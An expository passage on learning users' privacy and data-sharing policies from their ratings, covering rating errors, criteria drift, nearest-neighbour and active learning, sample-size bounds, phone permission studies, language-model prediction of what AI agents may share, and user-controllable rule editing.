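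Such errors tend to cancel out over many cases if they are random, but not if they are systematic. Suppose Alice gives her considered verdict on 90% of cases and slips at random on the rest. If she judges the same cases twice, her two verdicts will agree when both are considered or both are slips, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. So 82% agreement would suggest that about one verdict in ten is a slip. A learning program can handle random slips like these, and the resulting policy may be more consistent than Alice is. But if she is always stricter late in the evening because she is tired, her repeated verdicts may agree perfectly, and the program will learn the extra strictness as if it were her preference.

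Wu and colleagues suspected that the system's own decisions swayed their participants' ratings. This bias is also systematic. Asking users whether the decision swayed them would probably not help. In an experiment described by Nisbett and Wilson, 60 students guessed how people behave on average in various studies, some of them after learning how one person had behaved. Those who had this information said they relied on it moderately in every case, whether it had strongly influenced their guesses or had no effect. A safer check is to hide the phone's decision on a sample of requests and compare Alice's labels for them with her ratings of similar requests whose decisions she saw.

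People may also not have a settled preference before they write a rule or rate a decision. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed to a large body of evidence that people give systematically different answers when asked for a preference in logically equivalent ways. On this view, Alice partly forms her preference as she answers, so when her rating disagrees with her rule, the rating doesn't necessarily show what she wanted all along.

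### Criteria drift

Looking at cases also changes people's standards. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They had built EvalGen, a tool for checking large numbers of texts written by a language model. The user starts with criteria such as length or tone, which a language model can suggest, and marks a sample of texts good or bad. EvalGen generates several automatic checks for each criterion and keeps the ones that agree best with the marks.

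Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who used language models in their work, and had them grade texts. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the texts, but grading helped them decide what their criteria were. Even those who graded some texts before choosing criteria kept refining them, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged actual outputs. The study shows that this problem happens to professionals, but with nine people working on one prepared task, it cannot show how common the problem is.

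Kulesza and colleagues had described much the same thing in 2014 as "concept evolution". Their remedy, structured labelling, let people sort items within a category into groups of their own and revise those groups later. Someone labelling web pages as about gardening or not, for example, could group the pages about garden furniture and decide how to label them after seeing more pages. People labelled more consistently this way than with ordinary labelling.

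Criteria drift is a reason not to write all the rules at the start, because Alice has not yet seen the cases that will shape her standards. It is also a reason not to rely on her early ratings, because the old ratings in her phone's log may reflect standards she has since dropped. The same may be true of the PeopleFinder users who loosened their rules.

To tell drift in Alice's standards from random slips, the phone could show her ten requests she once wanted refused and ten she once wanted allowed, and have her judge them again. Suppose she now allows six of the first ten and still allows all of the second ten. If she were equally likely to slip on any request, all six changes would fall in the same group only about once in a hundred times. Her standards have therefore probably loosened, and the program should give her recent verdicts more weight.

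Early cases can also lead people to overcorrect. Shankar and colleagues cite a study in which people new to writing prompts generalised from single failures and threw out prompts that might have been good. A user who rewrites her policy after every bad decision could make the same mistake, which is a reason to show her how a change would affect other cases before it takes effect.

### Rules as commitments

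A rule and a verdict can also disagree without either being an error. Sometimes a person writes a rule because she expects to react differently when the case comes up. Alice may decide that her manager should not see her location at weekends. When he asks on a Saturday, refusing feels awkward, and she would say yes if the phone left it to her. A program that learned from her Saturday answers would infer that she wants to share her location. The rule preserves the decision she made when nobody was waiting for an answer, and once her manager knows that the phone always refuses, he has less reason to press her.

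A rule can also help the maker of a video treat commenters equally. If she hides rude comments one at a time, she may be more lenient with people she likes. The participants who watched the warm or cold teacher did not notice this kind of influence, so good intentions may not be enough to prevent it. A rule that ignores who wrote the comment removes at least the direct effect of whom she likes. A written rule can also be unfair, but other people can read it and object. This matters most when a policy divides something among other people, as in WeBuildAI, a project on distributing donated food.

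Other people may also need to know in advance what a system will do. If Alice has told Carol about the rule, Carol can rely on finding her between 9 and 5. Carol cannot plan around a model that changes every night to fit Alice's latest ratings, even if its decisions suit Alice slightly better. Alice might reasonably accept somewhat lower policy accuracy so that others can predict the system's decisions.

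Some old rules still aren't worth keeping. When the phone refused Bob at 17:20, Alice's objection exposed a flaw in her rule. If she objects on Saturday when it refuses her manager, she may only be giving in to pressure. The program receives the same rating, "wrong", in both cases. Alice could say which it was if the phone asked whether she wanted to change the rule or make a single exception. The timing of the question also matters, because she may call Saturday's refusal wrong while her manager is waiting but right on Monday.

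## Predicting a user's next decision from past ratings

The most direct way to use Alice's ratings is to have a program predict her next decision from them. For each new request, the program uses the requests she has already judged to estimate whether she would want this one allowed, then acts on the estimate without showing her a rule.

In most experiments on this method, people labeled cases themselves instead of rating a system's decisions. Seeing a system's decision can bias a user's verdict, so accuracy in everyday use could be lower than in these studies.

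### Voting by similar cases

A nearest-neighbour program, like the one that did well on PeopleFinder's laboratory data, decides a new case by taking a vote among the most similar past cases. Nadkarni, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Policy by Example*, explain their version with an employee whose note-taking app copies his notes to his employer's cloud storage. He wants to keep personal material out of that storage. He has labelled five kinds of note, and the app now has to decide about a sixth, a receipt he scanned at home.

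| Labelled case | His decision | Closeness to "receipt, home" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo, home | refuse | 0.75 |
| Photo, work | allow | 0.625 |
| Document | allow | 0.5 |
| Document, home | refuse | 0.75 |
| Memo, home | allow | 0.75 |

To compare two descriptions, the program considers every combination of their tags. "Receipt, home" and "photo, home" involve three tags, which can be present or absent in eight combinations. In two of these, one description fits and the other doesn't (home and receipt without photo, and home and photo without receipt). The descriptions agree on the remaining six, so their closeness is 6/8. In general, if *a* tags occur only in the first description, *b* only in the second and *k* in the two together,

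closeness = 1 − (2ᵃ + 2ᵇ − 2)/2ᵏ

The three notes from home are equally close to the receipt. Two count against copying it and one counts in favor, so the app doesn't copy the receipt to the cloud.

The user can also give some tags more weight. If the employee had labelled only the first three cases, a document from home would be equally close to the photo from home, which he refused, and the plain document, which he allowed. Extra weight on "home" would make the program refuse. If a vote is still tied, the program drops neighbours whose own nearest neighbours do not include the new case. If there is still no majority, it refuses.

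Nadkarni and colleagues tested the program with eight graduate students in computer security. The students described 246 situations from their own lives and labelled each one for five policies, such as whether their work email app could send the data out. This gave 1,230 labelled examples. The researchers then made 610 new cases by combining each student's tags at random, and the program correctly predicted the students' decisions in 76% of them.

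Always predicting each student's most common answer for a given policy would have been right 71% of the time. In the paper's results for each student and policy, the program beat this baseline in 20 of the 40 combinations, tied in nine and lost in 11. This is a modest gain from about 30 labelled situations per student.

The researchers traced 79 of the 141 mistakes to the weights. Most students had used one order of importance, chosen with privacy in mind, for all five policies, so medical tags outranked work tags even when the question was whether work documents could go to a personal cloud. The researchers calculate that correct weights would have raised accuracy to 89%, though they corrected the weights after seeing the right answers. The weights were the only part of the policy that students had to state in general terms, which people often do badly.

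Another 30 mistakes came from students who had changed their policy since labelling. One student had treated "school" and "work" as different things, then took a job at the school.

### Letting the program choose the cases

If Alice has already let 20 colleagues see her location on weekday mornings, her decision about a 21st colleague will teach the program very little. She will rate only a limited number of cases, so it makes sense to ask her about informative ones. In *active learning*, the program chooses the cases, usually those where its predictions are least certain.

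Fang and LeFevre (2010), in *Privacy Wizards for Social Networking Sites*, used a common form of active learning called uncertainty sampling. The program estimates the probability *p* that the user would allow each unlabelled case. It then asks about the case with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.47 when *p* is 0.9, and 0 when the program is certain.

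The method needs sensible probabilities. Suppose the note-taking app used its votes as probabilities. The receipt from home, with a vote of two to one, would have an entropy of 0.92. A receipt from work would have only one nearest neighbour, the photo from work, so its vote would be unanimous and its entropy zero. The app would therefore never ask the user about work receipts, even though its prediction would be based on a single label.

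Fang and LeFevre's program, called a wizard, decides which of a user's Facebook friends may see an item such as her date of birth. It has her label selected friends, then builds a decision tree from those labels to predict her choices for the rest. Its most useful features are communities, clusters of friends who mostly know each other, which it finds from the connections between friends. The user can stop labelling at any time, and the wizard then applies its predictions to all the remaining friends, even where those predictions are uncertain.

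To test the wizard, 45 people, mostly colleagues of the researchers, said which profile items they wanted only some friends to see. They then labelled all their friends, 219 on average, for each of those items. This produced 64 complete policies, which let the researchers simulate different ways of asking for labels. After 25 labels, the wizard's settings were more than 90% accurate on average.

Much of this accuracy did not depend on choosing which friends to ask about. The researchers compared the wizard with the same kind of decision tree trained on randomly chosen friends. They also tried giving every unlabelled friend the user's more common answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over every possible number of labels, from none to the whole friends list.

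| | Chosen friends | Random friends | User's commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 policies | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| Policies where 10% of friends or fewer get the rarer answer | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Policies where 30–50% of friends get the rarer answer | 92% | 88% | 80% |
| Friends added later | 82% | 81% | 74% |

Choosing which questions to ask helped most when a user's answers were evenly divided. It made almost no difference for friends added later. That situation is the most like Alice's, because her phone has to decide future requests.

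The choice of features had a larger effect. The wizard averaged 94% accuracy with communities alone and 87% with profile facts such as age, education and political views instead. With communities, profile facts and online activities together, accuracy was 92%. Additional attributes can make learning harder because they give a program more ways to fit a few labels by chance.

Nadkarni and colleagues instead used active learning to find mistakes in labels the user had already given. Their program looks for labels that conflict with those of similar cases. In the employee's list, it would pick out the memo from home, which he allowed although he refused the photo and the document. Allowing the memo may have been a mistake or a deliberate exception, so the program prompts him to check that decision.

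Three months after labelling their examples, the students reviewed them by hand and found 16 errors. The program's questions then led them to another 80, so at least 96 of the 1,230 labels (7.8%) were wrong by the students' own later judgement. However, the program proposed a new answer and asked "Agree?", which may have encouraged some students to agree. After three months, it is also not always easy to tell an error from a change of mind.

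### How many ratings are enough?

Suppose a program handles requests for Alice's location, and each request has ten yes/no attributes, such as whether the person asking is a colleague and whether it is a weekday. A rule can require each attribute, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. The program picks any rule that agrees with all of Alice's ratings so far and uses it to predict her next decision.

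The danger is that a bad rule has agreed with her ratings by luck. Call a rule bad if it would decide more than a share *ε* of future cases wrongly. The chance that a bad rule agrees with one randomly chosen rating is less than 1 − *ε*, and the chance that it agrees with *n* of them is less than (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which is never more than e^(−*εn*). If there are |*H*| possible rules, the chance that at least one bad rule survives is therefore at most |*H*|e^(−*εn*). To keep this below *δ*, the program needs

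*n* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*))

With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, this gives 10 × (10.99 + 3.00) = 139.9, so 140 rated cases are enough. If Alice rates five a day, she will need 28 days. With that many ratings, the program has at least a 95% chance of learning a rule that is right at least 90% of the time.

The number of ratings needed grows slowly with the number of possible rules. An eleventh attribute triples the number of rules but adds only 11 ratings. If Alice needs two rules, such as one for colleagues and one for family, there are at most 59,049² possible pairs, and the number of ratings needed rises to 250, or 50 days' worth.

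These figures are sufficient, but a program can often learn from fewer ratings, as the Facebook wizard did. In the ideal case for active learning, every answer would eliminate half of the remaining rules, so 16 answers would single out one rule from 65,536 (2¹⁶). Real questions rarely divide the rules so evenly. If Alice allows only a narrow range of requests, most of her answers will be "refuse", and each will eliminate few rules.

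The calculation also makes three assumptions, none of which is safe in practice:

- **The rated cases are a random sample of the cases the policy will decide.** Active learning deliberately breaks this assumption, and so does a user who rates only the decisions that annoyed her.
- **The ratings are consistent.** If one in ten of Alice's verdicts is a slip, even the correct rule will disagree with about 14 of her 140 ratings, and the program will discard it.
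- **The true policy is among those considered.** If Alice's decisions depend on whether she has a meeting, and none of the ten attributes records this, there may be no rule that fits all her ratings.

When the ratings contain slips or the true policy is missing, the program can only look for the rule with the fewest disagreements. To estimate every rule's error rate to within *ε*, with probability 1 − *δ*, it is enough to have

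*n* ≥ (1/2*ε*²)(ln|*H*| + ln(2/*δ*))

With the same values as before, this comes to 734 ratings. At five a day, Alice would need 147 days, and her wishes could easily change in that time.

### Rare cases and one-sided feedback

A policy that is right 90% of the time can still get the same rare case wrong every time. Suppose one request in 500 comes from Alice's former partner, who must never see where she is. At five requests a day, she will wait 100 days on average for the first one, and there is a 37% chance that she will wait longer. There is only about a 24% chance that her first 140 rated cases include one.

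Until then, the program has to decide based on similar past requests. If the former partner is still in Alice's contacts and knows many of her friends, his request may well most resemble those from friends, which she usually allows. She could rate the disclosure "wrong" afterwards, but he would already know where she was. A written rule that names him covers the case from the first day. A learning program that handles everyday requests can easily include a few such rules.

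Ratings can also be missing for a whole class of decisions. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 comments on a video. It hides 200, including 50 that the video's maker would have kept, and shows 800, including 40 that she wants removed. She can complain about the 40, but she never sees the 50. The filter's accuracy is 95% on the comments she sees (760 out of 800) but 91% overall (910 out of 1,000), because it was right to hide only 150 of the 200.

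If the filter learns only from her complaints, all of them will push it to hide more. It will then hide more comments she would have kept, and she will not see those either. The filter could correct for this by showing her a random sample of what it has hidden. If she looked at 40 hidden comments, she would find about ten mistakes.

A user may be more likely to miss an AI agent's mistake when it shares too much than when it shares too little. If the agent withholds a passport number that an airline needs, the booking fails and she finds out. If it sends the airline her home address for no reason, the booking still goes through, and she may never know.

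### Learning phone permissions

Older versions of Android asked users to grant all of an app's permissions when they installed it. Later versions asked the first time an app wanted a certain kind of data and reused the answer from then on. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) compared both approaches to a program that learned from users' decisions.

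The researchers studied 131 people who used modified phones for more than 20 days each. About once a day, the phone asked whether the user would have allowed an app to get the data it had just requested. The answer had no effect on the app. They collected 4,224 answers, 60% of which were refusals, and used them to simulate what each method would have decided.

For the median participant, decisions based on asking at installation matched 25% of the answers, and those based on asking on first use matched 84%. The learning program was a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between allowed and refused cases. Its inputs included the kind of data, the time of day, whether the app was visible on the screen and how often users had refused similar requests. It learned first from the other participants' answers, then added the new user's. After 12 answers from that user, about as many as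 asking on first use requires, its decisions matched 96.8% of the answers.

Users differed widely, which the medians don't show. Just over half of the participants (53%) gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Wijesekera and colleagues call them "Defaulters", and their decisions are easy to predict. The other 47%, the "Contextuals", changed their answers with the circumstances. Asking on first use was right for them only 64% of the time. The learning program reduced their errors by 43%, which implies an accuracy of about 80% for the people who most need a program that takes context into account.

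The questions also mostly covered common requests, which the researchers favoured because they cause the most interruptions. More than half were about the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal where a phone is, and fewer than 1% were about browsing history. The 96.8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the program would handle rare requests.

The program could also make predictions for people who had never answered a question. It used the circumstances of a request and habits such as how someone unlocked the phone or browsed the web, and it matched the median newcomer's decisions 75% of the time. This worked well for Defaulters (93%) but was little better than a coin toss for Contextuals (56%).

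### Predicting what an AI agent may share

A phone has a fixed list of permission types, but an AI agent may need almost any kind of data, including kinds its designers did not anticipate. A program trained on a fixed list cannot handle a new type of data until somebody retrains it. A language model can read a description of the request and compare it with the user's earlier decisions.

Wu and colleagues tested a model whose prompt contains the user's past decisions, along with her age group, education, gender and attitudes to privacy and AI. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns from examples in its input, without changes to its internal parameters. The prompt also includes predictions from collaborative filtering, which finds users with similar past decisions on the assumption that they will continue to agree.

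Collaborative filtering alone was 83.3% accurate, the language model alone 84.4%, and the combination 85.1%. These differences are small, but the combination also reduced the share of unwanted requests that the model allowed, from 17.9% to 15.2%.

Errors were concentrated in sensitive data. The model was always right about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59% accurate on payment details, mainly because it withheld them from tasks for which users would have shared them. Accuracy also varied by user. The model predicted every decision correctly for about one in eight users, but was only 49% accurate for one person who readily shared data for travel and health but not for finance and shopping, because it wrongly applied patterns from one group of tasks to the other.

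The test left out many difficult cases. Participants could answer "always share" or "never share", or they could share or refuse once and ask the agent to check again next time. Wu and colleagues trained and tested the model only on the "always" and "never" answers, which made up fewer than half of the total. The results therefore don't show how well the model would predict decisions on which users wanted to be consulted again.

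Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *CIDER*, using 60 situations in which somebody shares information that social norms would keep private, such as a coach telling a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. For each situation they wrote nine messages, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifiability, from anonymous to fully named. Each of 169 people judged the messages for eight to ten situations, answering yes or no to each message. The researchers then gave 12 language models a person's answers for up to six situations and had them predict that person's answers for another.

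| | Wu and colleagues' combined model | GPT-5.4 in *CIDER* |
|---|---|---|
| No past decisions | 66.9% | 61.9% |
| A few | 77.7% (1–4 tasks) | 65.4% (1 situation) |
| The most tested | 85.1% (4–16 tasks) | 72.5% (6 situations) |
| Always answering "yes" | 69% | about 50% |

GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 72.5%, which is about 22 points better than always saying yes. Wu and colleagues' model scored higher, at 85.1%, but improved on that baseline by 16 points. The studies used different questions and different people, so their results don't show which model predicts better. In both studies, a few past decisions made predictions considerably more accurate. Without any, Wu and colleagues' model was slightly less accurate than always granting permission.

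GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 65.9% when Guo and colleagues gave it the yes and no answers for six situations but removed the descriptions, so its predictions depended on the descriptions as well as the pattern of answers. Smaller models benefited less from the descriptions, and some did slightly worse with them than with simple labels for detail and identifiability. A user who wants to keep her data on her own phone would probably have to accept a smaller model and less accurate predictions.

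Some predictions were wrong about all nine messages. In 60% of these cases, the model predicted that the person would refuse every message, but the person accepted them all. In the coach example, GPT-5.4 predicted that the user would object because of a professional duty of confidentiality, but the user accepted all nine. In another case, it predicted that a user would be comfortable sharing his own financial information, but he rejected every version. The models sometimes gave more weight to general norms than to a particular person's history, which personal ratings are supposed to prevent.

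A description of a person is a weak substitute for her past decisions. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models information about 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The information covered people's experience with AI, their stated attitudes to privacy and, for some, their demographics, but not their decisions in other cases. The best model correctly predicted 40.4% of their answers. Most of the answers were on four- or five-point scales, where random guessing would be right 20–25% of the time, so this figure is not comparable with accuracy on yes/no questions. Flemings and Annavaram also found that stated privacy attitudes were often not the best predictor, because people who say they are worried about their data may share it anyway.

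### When the prediction is uncertain

A program that can estimate its own confidence can decide the clear cases and leave the others to the user. With a strict confidence threshold, Wu and colleagues' model decided only 25.9% of requests, and was 94.4% accurate on those. If an agent made 20 requests for Alice's data every day, the model would decide about five of them, with roughly two mistakes a week, and Alice would have to answer the other 15. The models in *CIDER* had to answer yes or no to every request.

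The right threshold depends on how bad each outcome is. Let *p* be the estimated probability that Alice wants a request allowed. Assign a penalty of 1 to a wrongful refusal, *w* to a wrongful disclosure, and *c* to asking her a question. The expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*w* for allowing the request, *p* for refusing it, and *c* for asking. The program should choose the option with the lowest expected penalty. If *w* is 5 and *c* is 0.2, it should allow the request only if *p* is above 0.96, refuse if *p* is below 0.2, and otherwise ask.

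The threshold could also vary with the request. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about whether they could undo an agent's action, which is a reason to require more confidence before an agent sends data than before it edits a draft.

Wijesekera and colleagues proposed that the phone ask the user whenever the more likely answer had a probability below 0.6. After 12 answers from each user, this would have affected only ten of the 131 participants, for whom about 18% of predictions fell below the threshold. Apps requested sensitive data about every six seconds, so these users would have faced nearly two questions a minute. The researchers suggested limiting these users' questions and accepting lower accuracy. But the program was right only about 60% of the time for the median person in this group, so it would often have made the wrong decision for the users whose preferences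 were hardest to learn.

Asking only about uncertain cases also prevents Alice from correcting mistakes the agent makes confidently. Wu and colleagues' model is wrong in about one in 18 of its confident decisions. If the agent treats Alice's silence as agreement, it may even become more confident in a mistake. To find such errors, the agent would have to show her a few randomly chosen confident decisions as well.

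## Turning ratings into proposed rule changes

User-controllable policy learning keeps Alice's written rules and uses her ratings to propose small changes to them. A program that only predicts her decisions gives her no rules to read or edit.

Kelley, Hankes Drielsma, Sadeh and Cranor introduced the method in *User-controllable learning of security and privacy policies*. They give the details in their patent application, using PeopleFinder as the main example.

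### Generating small edits

The program starts from the policy in force and generates variations of it. In the PeopleFinder version, each variation comes from one of these edits:

- delete a rule, or add one that lets a particular person see the user's location during a certain time span on a certain day
- move the start or end of a time span by up to an hour, in either direction
- add a day to a rule or remove one
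- add a person to a group or remove one

The method is a form of neighbourhood search, in which the current policy's neighbours are the policies one edit away from it. The edits resemble those people make by hand. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues observed that PeopleFinder's users generally made small changes when they tried to improve their policies themselves.

A person can consider only a few of the possible changes. Suppose Alice has ten contacts and her rules can start and end on any half-hour. Each of the seven days of the week has 1,176 possible time spans, so there are 10 × 7 × 1,176 = 82,320 ways to add a rule, before counting other edits. The program scored only a random sample of neighbours. In the researchers' tests, 1,000 neighbours were generally enough, and larger samples did not improve the results much.

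A fairly small sample can work because many different edits fix the same mistake. For example, any new rule for Bob on Tuesdays with a time span that included 17:20 would have let him through then. If one neighbour in 200 is a good proposal, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains no good proposals is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Some edits have wider effects than their wording suggests. If Alice removes Dan from the group "colleagues" because he asked too often in the evenings, every rule that mentions colleagues stops applying to him, including the one for working hours.

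### Scoring the candidates

The program gives each candidate policy a score, and lower scores are better:

score = *γ* × (bad ratings) + *ρ* × (complexity) + *φ* × (distance from the current policy)

The program counts bad ratings by applying the candidate to the logged requests and comparing the candidate's decisions with Alice's verdicts. Complexity can be the number of rules, and distance the number of edits. The Greek letters are weights that the designer chooses.

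In an invented example, Alice's phone still has its single rule, which shows her location to colleagues on weekdays between 9:00 and 17:00. By Friday she has rated two refusals as wrong, one of Bob's request at 17:20 on Tuesday and one of Carol's at 17:35 on Thursday. Each bad rating adds a penalty of 1, each rule 0.5 and each edit 0.25.

| Policy | Bad ratings | Rules | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
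| Current policy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5 |
| Extend the hours to 18:00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Add a rule for Bob, Tuesdays 17:00–18:00 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25 |

The phone would propose the longer hours first. The rule for Bob is also better than the current policy, but only slightly, because it doesn't allow Carol's request and makes the policy longer.

The result depends heavily on how the designer measures distance. Counting edits makes the two proposals look equally cautious, because each takes one edit. But if Alice has 12 colleagues, the longer hours expose her location for an extra 60 person-hours a week (12 people for one hour on five days), while the rule for Bob adds only one person-hour. Suppose the program added 0.25 to a proposal's score for each person-hour instead of each edit. The longer hours would then score 15.5 and the rule for Bob would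 still score 2.25, so the phone would propose the rule for Bob.

Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues suggest measures of this kind, such as counting the decisions that would change, or drawing both policies as geometric shapes and measuring the volume between them. The number of edits is probably a better guide to whether Alice will understand a proposal, while person-hours are a better guide to how much it discloses. In their own location test, the researchers limited how many edits the program could make at once and used no distance penalty. They measured complexity by the number of rules and by how many groups, people and weekly time patterns the rules mentioned.

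The basic score also weights both kinds of mistake equally, so a designer who considers unwanted disclosures worse than wrongful refusals would have to weight the disclosures more heavily.

### Why fewer bad ratings can mean a worse policy

A program scored only on how well its policy matched past ratings could write a separate rule for every request that Alice wanted allowed, each covering one person for one minute. This policy would match all her ratings but refuse almost every new request. It is an extreme case of *overfitting*, which happens when a policy fits accidental details of the cases used to build it and so does worse on new ones. The complexity penalty is meant to prevent this and to keep the policy readable.

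With the weights in the example, an extra rule adds a penalty of 0.5 for complexity and 0.25 for the edit, so it improves the score if it removes a single bad rating. Suppose Alice accidentally taps "wrong" on the refusal of Dan at 21:05. The phone could then propose showing him her location on Tuesdays between 21:00 and 22:00. If the complexity penalty were 1 per rule instead of 0.5, the total penalty would be 1.25, which exceeds the gain of 1 from removing the bad rating, so the phone would not propose the rule. In general, adding a rule improves the score only if it removes more than (*ρ* + *φ*)/*γ* bad ratings.

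This protection weakens as the log grows. If one rating in ten is a slip, 50 ratings contain about five slips and 500 contain about 50. The penalty for adding a rule stays the same, but with more slips, two or three are more likely to fall close enough together to justify one. Using the share of bad ratings instead of their number would avoid this, but it would make the program slow to propose a rule for somebody who rarely asks.

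Alice is a second safeguard, because she can reject a bad proposal. She would probably notice that a rule for Dan at nine in the evening makes no sense. But she may accept a proposal to let Carol see her until 18:00 on Thursdays because it sounds reasonable, even if it is based on one accidental tap.

### Choosing what to show

Three proposals to extend Alice's hours to 17:40, 17:45 and 17:50 would give her very little choice. The full score therefore has a fourth term, diversity, which applies to a set of proposals as a whole. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues suggest measuring it by entropy, which rises as the proposals become more varied. But their formula adds the diversity term to a score where lower is better, so a designer would have to give entropy a negative sign.

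The patent application includes several designs for presenting proposals. In a firewall design, a message tells the user that she is often dissatisfied when a certain kind of traffic is rejected, and lists three possible changes. She can click on one, edit its details, accept or reject it, and undo it later. In a location-sharing design, she drags the end of a time bar to one of three suggested positions. The screen also summarizes past requests from three friends, with a star for decisions she rated correct and an X for those she rated wrong, so she can see why the program suggests a change.

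Alice's response to a proposal can also serve as feedback. In practice, the system has to take rejections into account somehow. If she turns down the longer hours and her ratings stay the same, that proposal will still have the best score at the next review, and the phone will keep offering it.

### A test with simulated users

The researchers tested the method by simulation. They took the typical complexity of people's first policies, the number of requests people received and the frequency of rule revisions from the logs of PeopleFinder's trials, which involved over 100 participants. Each simulated user received an average of five requests a day, reviewed the decisions every other day and made one change to the policy at each review. The program used all the ratings so far to pick its best proposal.

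Average accuracy over 50 runs rose from about 60% to about 80% after two weeks and about 90% after four to five weeks. At that pace, a user makes seven edits and rates 70 requests in the first two weeks. Reaching 90% takes 14 to 17 edits and 140 to 175 ratings in total.

The simulated users always accepted the top suggestion. A real user may reject a good proposal because she does not understand it, or accept a bad one because it sounds like something she would write. If Alice accepted only half of the good proposals, she might need about twice as long to reach the same accuracy. The simulation therefore tests the search and the score, but not whether people can understand and control the changes. That understanding and control is the main reason to prefer this method to an ordinary learning program.

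Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues warn against strictly comparing the simulation's results with the 79% accuracy that PeopleFinder's users reached by hand. Those users had real requests and could ignore the audit screen for days, whereas the simulated users reviewed their decisions on schedule. The patent application doesn't mention any accidental ratings or changes of mind in the simulation, either of which would have slowed learning.

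The researchers also let the program combine several edits into one proposal. Accuracy rose slightly faster, but the search needed more computing and the proposals were probably harder to understand. But a program limited to single edits can miss a simple solution. Suppose four colleagues each ask for Alice's location once at 19:30, on different evenings, and the system refuses them all, although she wants them to see it. Moving the end of her working hours from 17:00 to 18:00 would fix none of these refusals, so that edit makes the score worse. A rule for one colleague fixes one refusal, so after four reviews Alice could have four extra rules. A proposal that combined three one-hour moves would extend her existing rule to 20:00 and fix all four refusals.

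### Learning regions in space and time

Three years later, a Carnegie Mellon group tried a statistical version of the method on policies from real users. *User-Controllable Learning of Location Privacy Policies with Gaussian Mixture Models* (Cranshaw, Mugan and Sadeh, 2011) used data from Locaccino, an application whose users drew rectangles on a map and chose who could see their location there and when. For example, a user could let her mother see her location on campus on Wednesdays between 10 and 5. Each rule is a box in three dimensions: latitude, longitude and the hour of the week.

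The program represents the places and times where sharing is acceptable as a *Gaussian mixture*, a collection of bell-shaped clusters. Each cluster has a centre, a spread in every dimension and a weight that reflects its share of the data. A second mixture represents those where the user wants to refuse. For a new request, the program chooses the decision that the two mixtures make more probable.

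To show a cluster to the user as a rule, the program draws a box around the cluster's centre. For example, if the centre is at 13:30 on Wednesday with a spread of 1 hour 45 minutes, and the box extends two spreads either way, the rule covers 10:00 to 17:00. The program then removes any part of the box that overlaps a region where the user wants to refuse.

Fitting new mixtures whenever labels arrive could change all the boxes at once. To avoid this, the program fits an unrestricted model but uses it only as a guide. It pairs each cluster in the current model with the most similar available cluster in the new one, then moves the current model one step toward the new one by adding a cluster, deleting one or swapping one for its partner. It keeps the change only if the resulting mixture fits the data better.

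Cranshaw and colleagues tested this on 88 policies from 11 users, always predicting decisions that came later than the training data. After 30 rounds, the unrestricted model was 87% accurate and the best incremental version 85%. In rounds when the incremental version changed, it changed less than half as much as the unrestricted model, according to a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Accuracy depended more on how the program chose each change than on keeping changes small. A version that always changed the most mismatched cluster reached only 76%, possibly because it kept trying much the same change when that change failed to improve the fit. Versions with some randomness could move on to another cluster.

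The labels came from rules that participants had already written, so an accuracy of 85% means that the program reproduced most of the decisions those rules would make, whether or not the participants would have approved of them. The labels also contained no accidental errors, and there were far more of them than people could provide by hand. Each round added 75 labelled observations, which would take somebody who rates five decisions a day 15 days to provide. Nobody looked at the proposed boxes in this study either, and Cranshaw and colleagues say that a user study is needed to find out whether small changes are easier to use.

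### Correcting a rule with an exception

The methods described so far infer a rule from several ratings. An older method, *ripple-down rules*, needs only one wrong decision because the user supplies the missing condition. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) traces the method to a medical system at the Garvan Institute that added clinical comments to laboratory reports for family doctors. The staff who maintained the system from 1984 grew frustrated with updating its rules.

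Their problem was common among expert systems, the programs of that period that stored specialists' knowledge as rules. Adding a rule was easy, but according to *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, new rules invariably affected the system's existing performance. One cause is *rule conflict*, in which two rules apply to the same case and require different decisions. Suppose Alice has a rule that shows colleagues her location between 9 and 5, and adds another that hides it whenever she is at a clinic. If her colleague Dan asks where she is at 11:00 while she is at a clinic, both rules apply. The system needs a way to choose between them, and whichever way it uses, the new rule may change decisions that Alice was happy with.

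PeopleFinder avoided such contradictions because users could write only rules that allowed requests. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues also assume in their basic model that no two rules conflict. Ripple-down rules can contain opposite decisions because each exception belongs to a particular rule and overrides only that one.

When Alice creates a rule, the system stores the case that prompted it, called the rule's *cornerstone case*. Suppose Bob's request on Tuesday prompted the rule for colleagues. When Alice objects to the decision about Dan, the system can compare Dan's request with Bob's.

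| | Bob's request (cornerstone case) | Dan's request |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Bob, a colleague | Dan, a colleague |
| When | Tuesday, 10:15 | Thursday, 11:00 |
| Where Alice was | at the office | at a clinic |
| What she wanted | show | refuse |

Alice has to choose at least one difference that justifies the new decision. If she chooses the place, the system adds "except when I am at a clinic" under the rule for colleagues. Bob's request does not meet this condition, so the decision on it stays the same. An exception can have its own exceptions. If Alice later wants her assistant to find her even at a clinic, she adds that under the clinic exception. In the purest form of the method, she never changes or deletes a rule.

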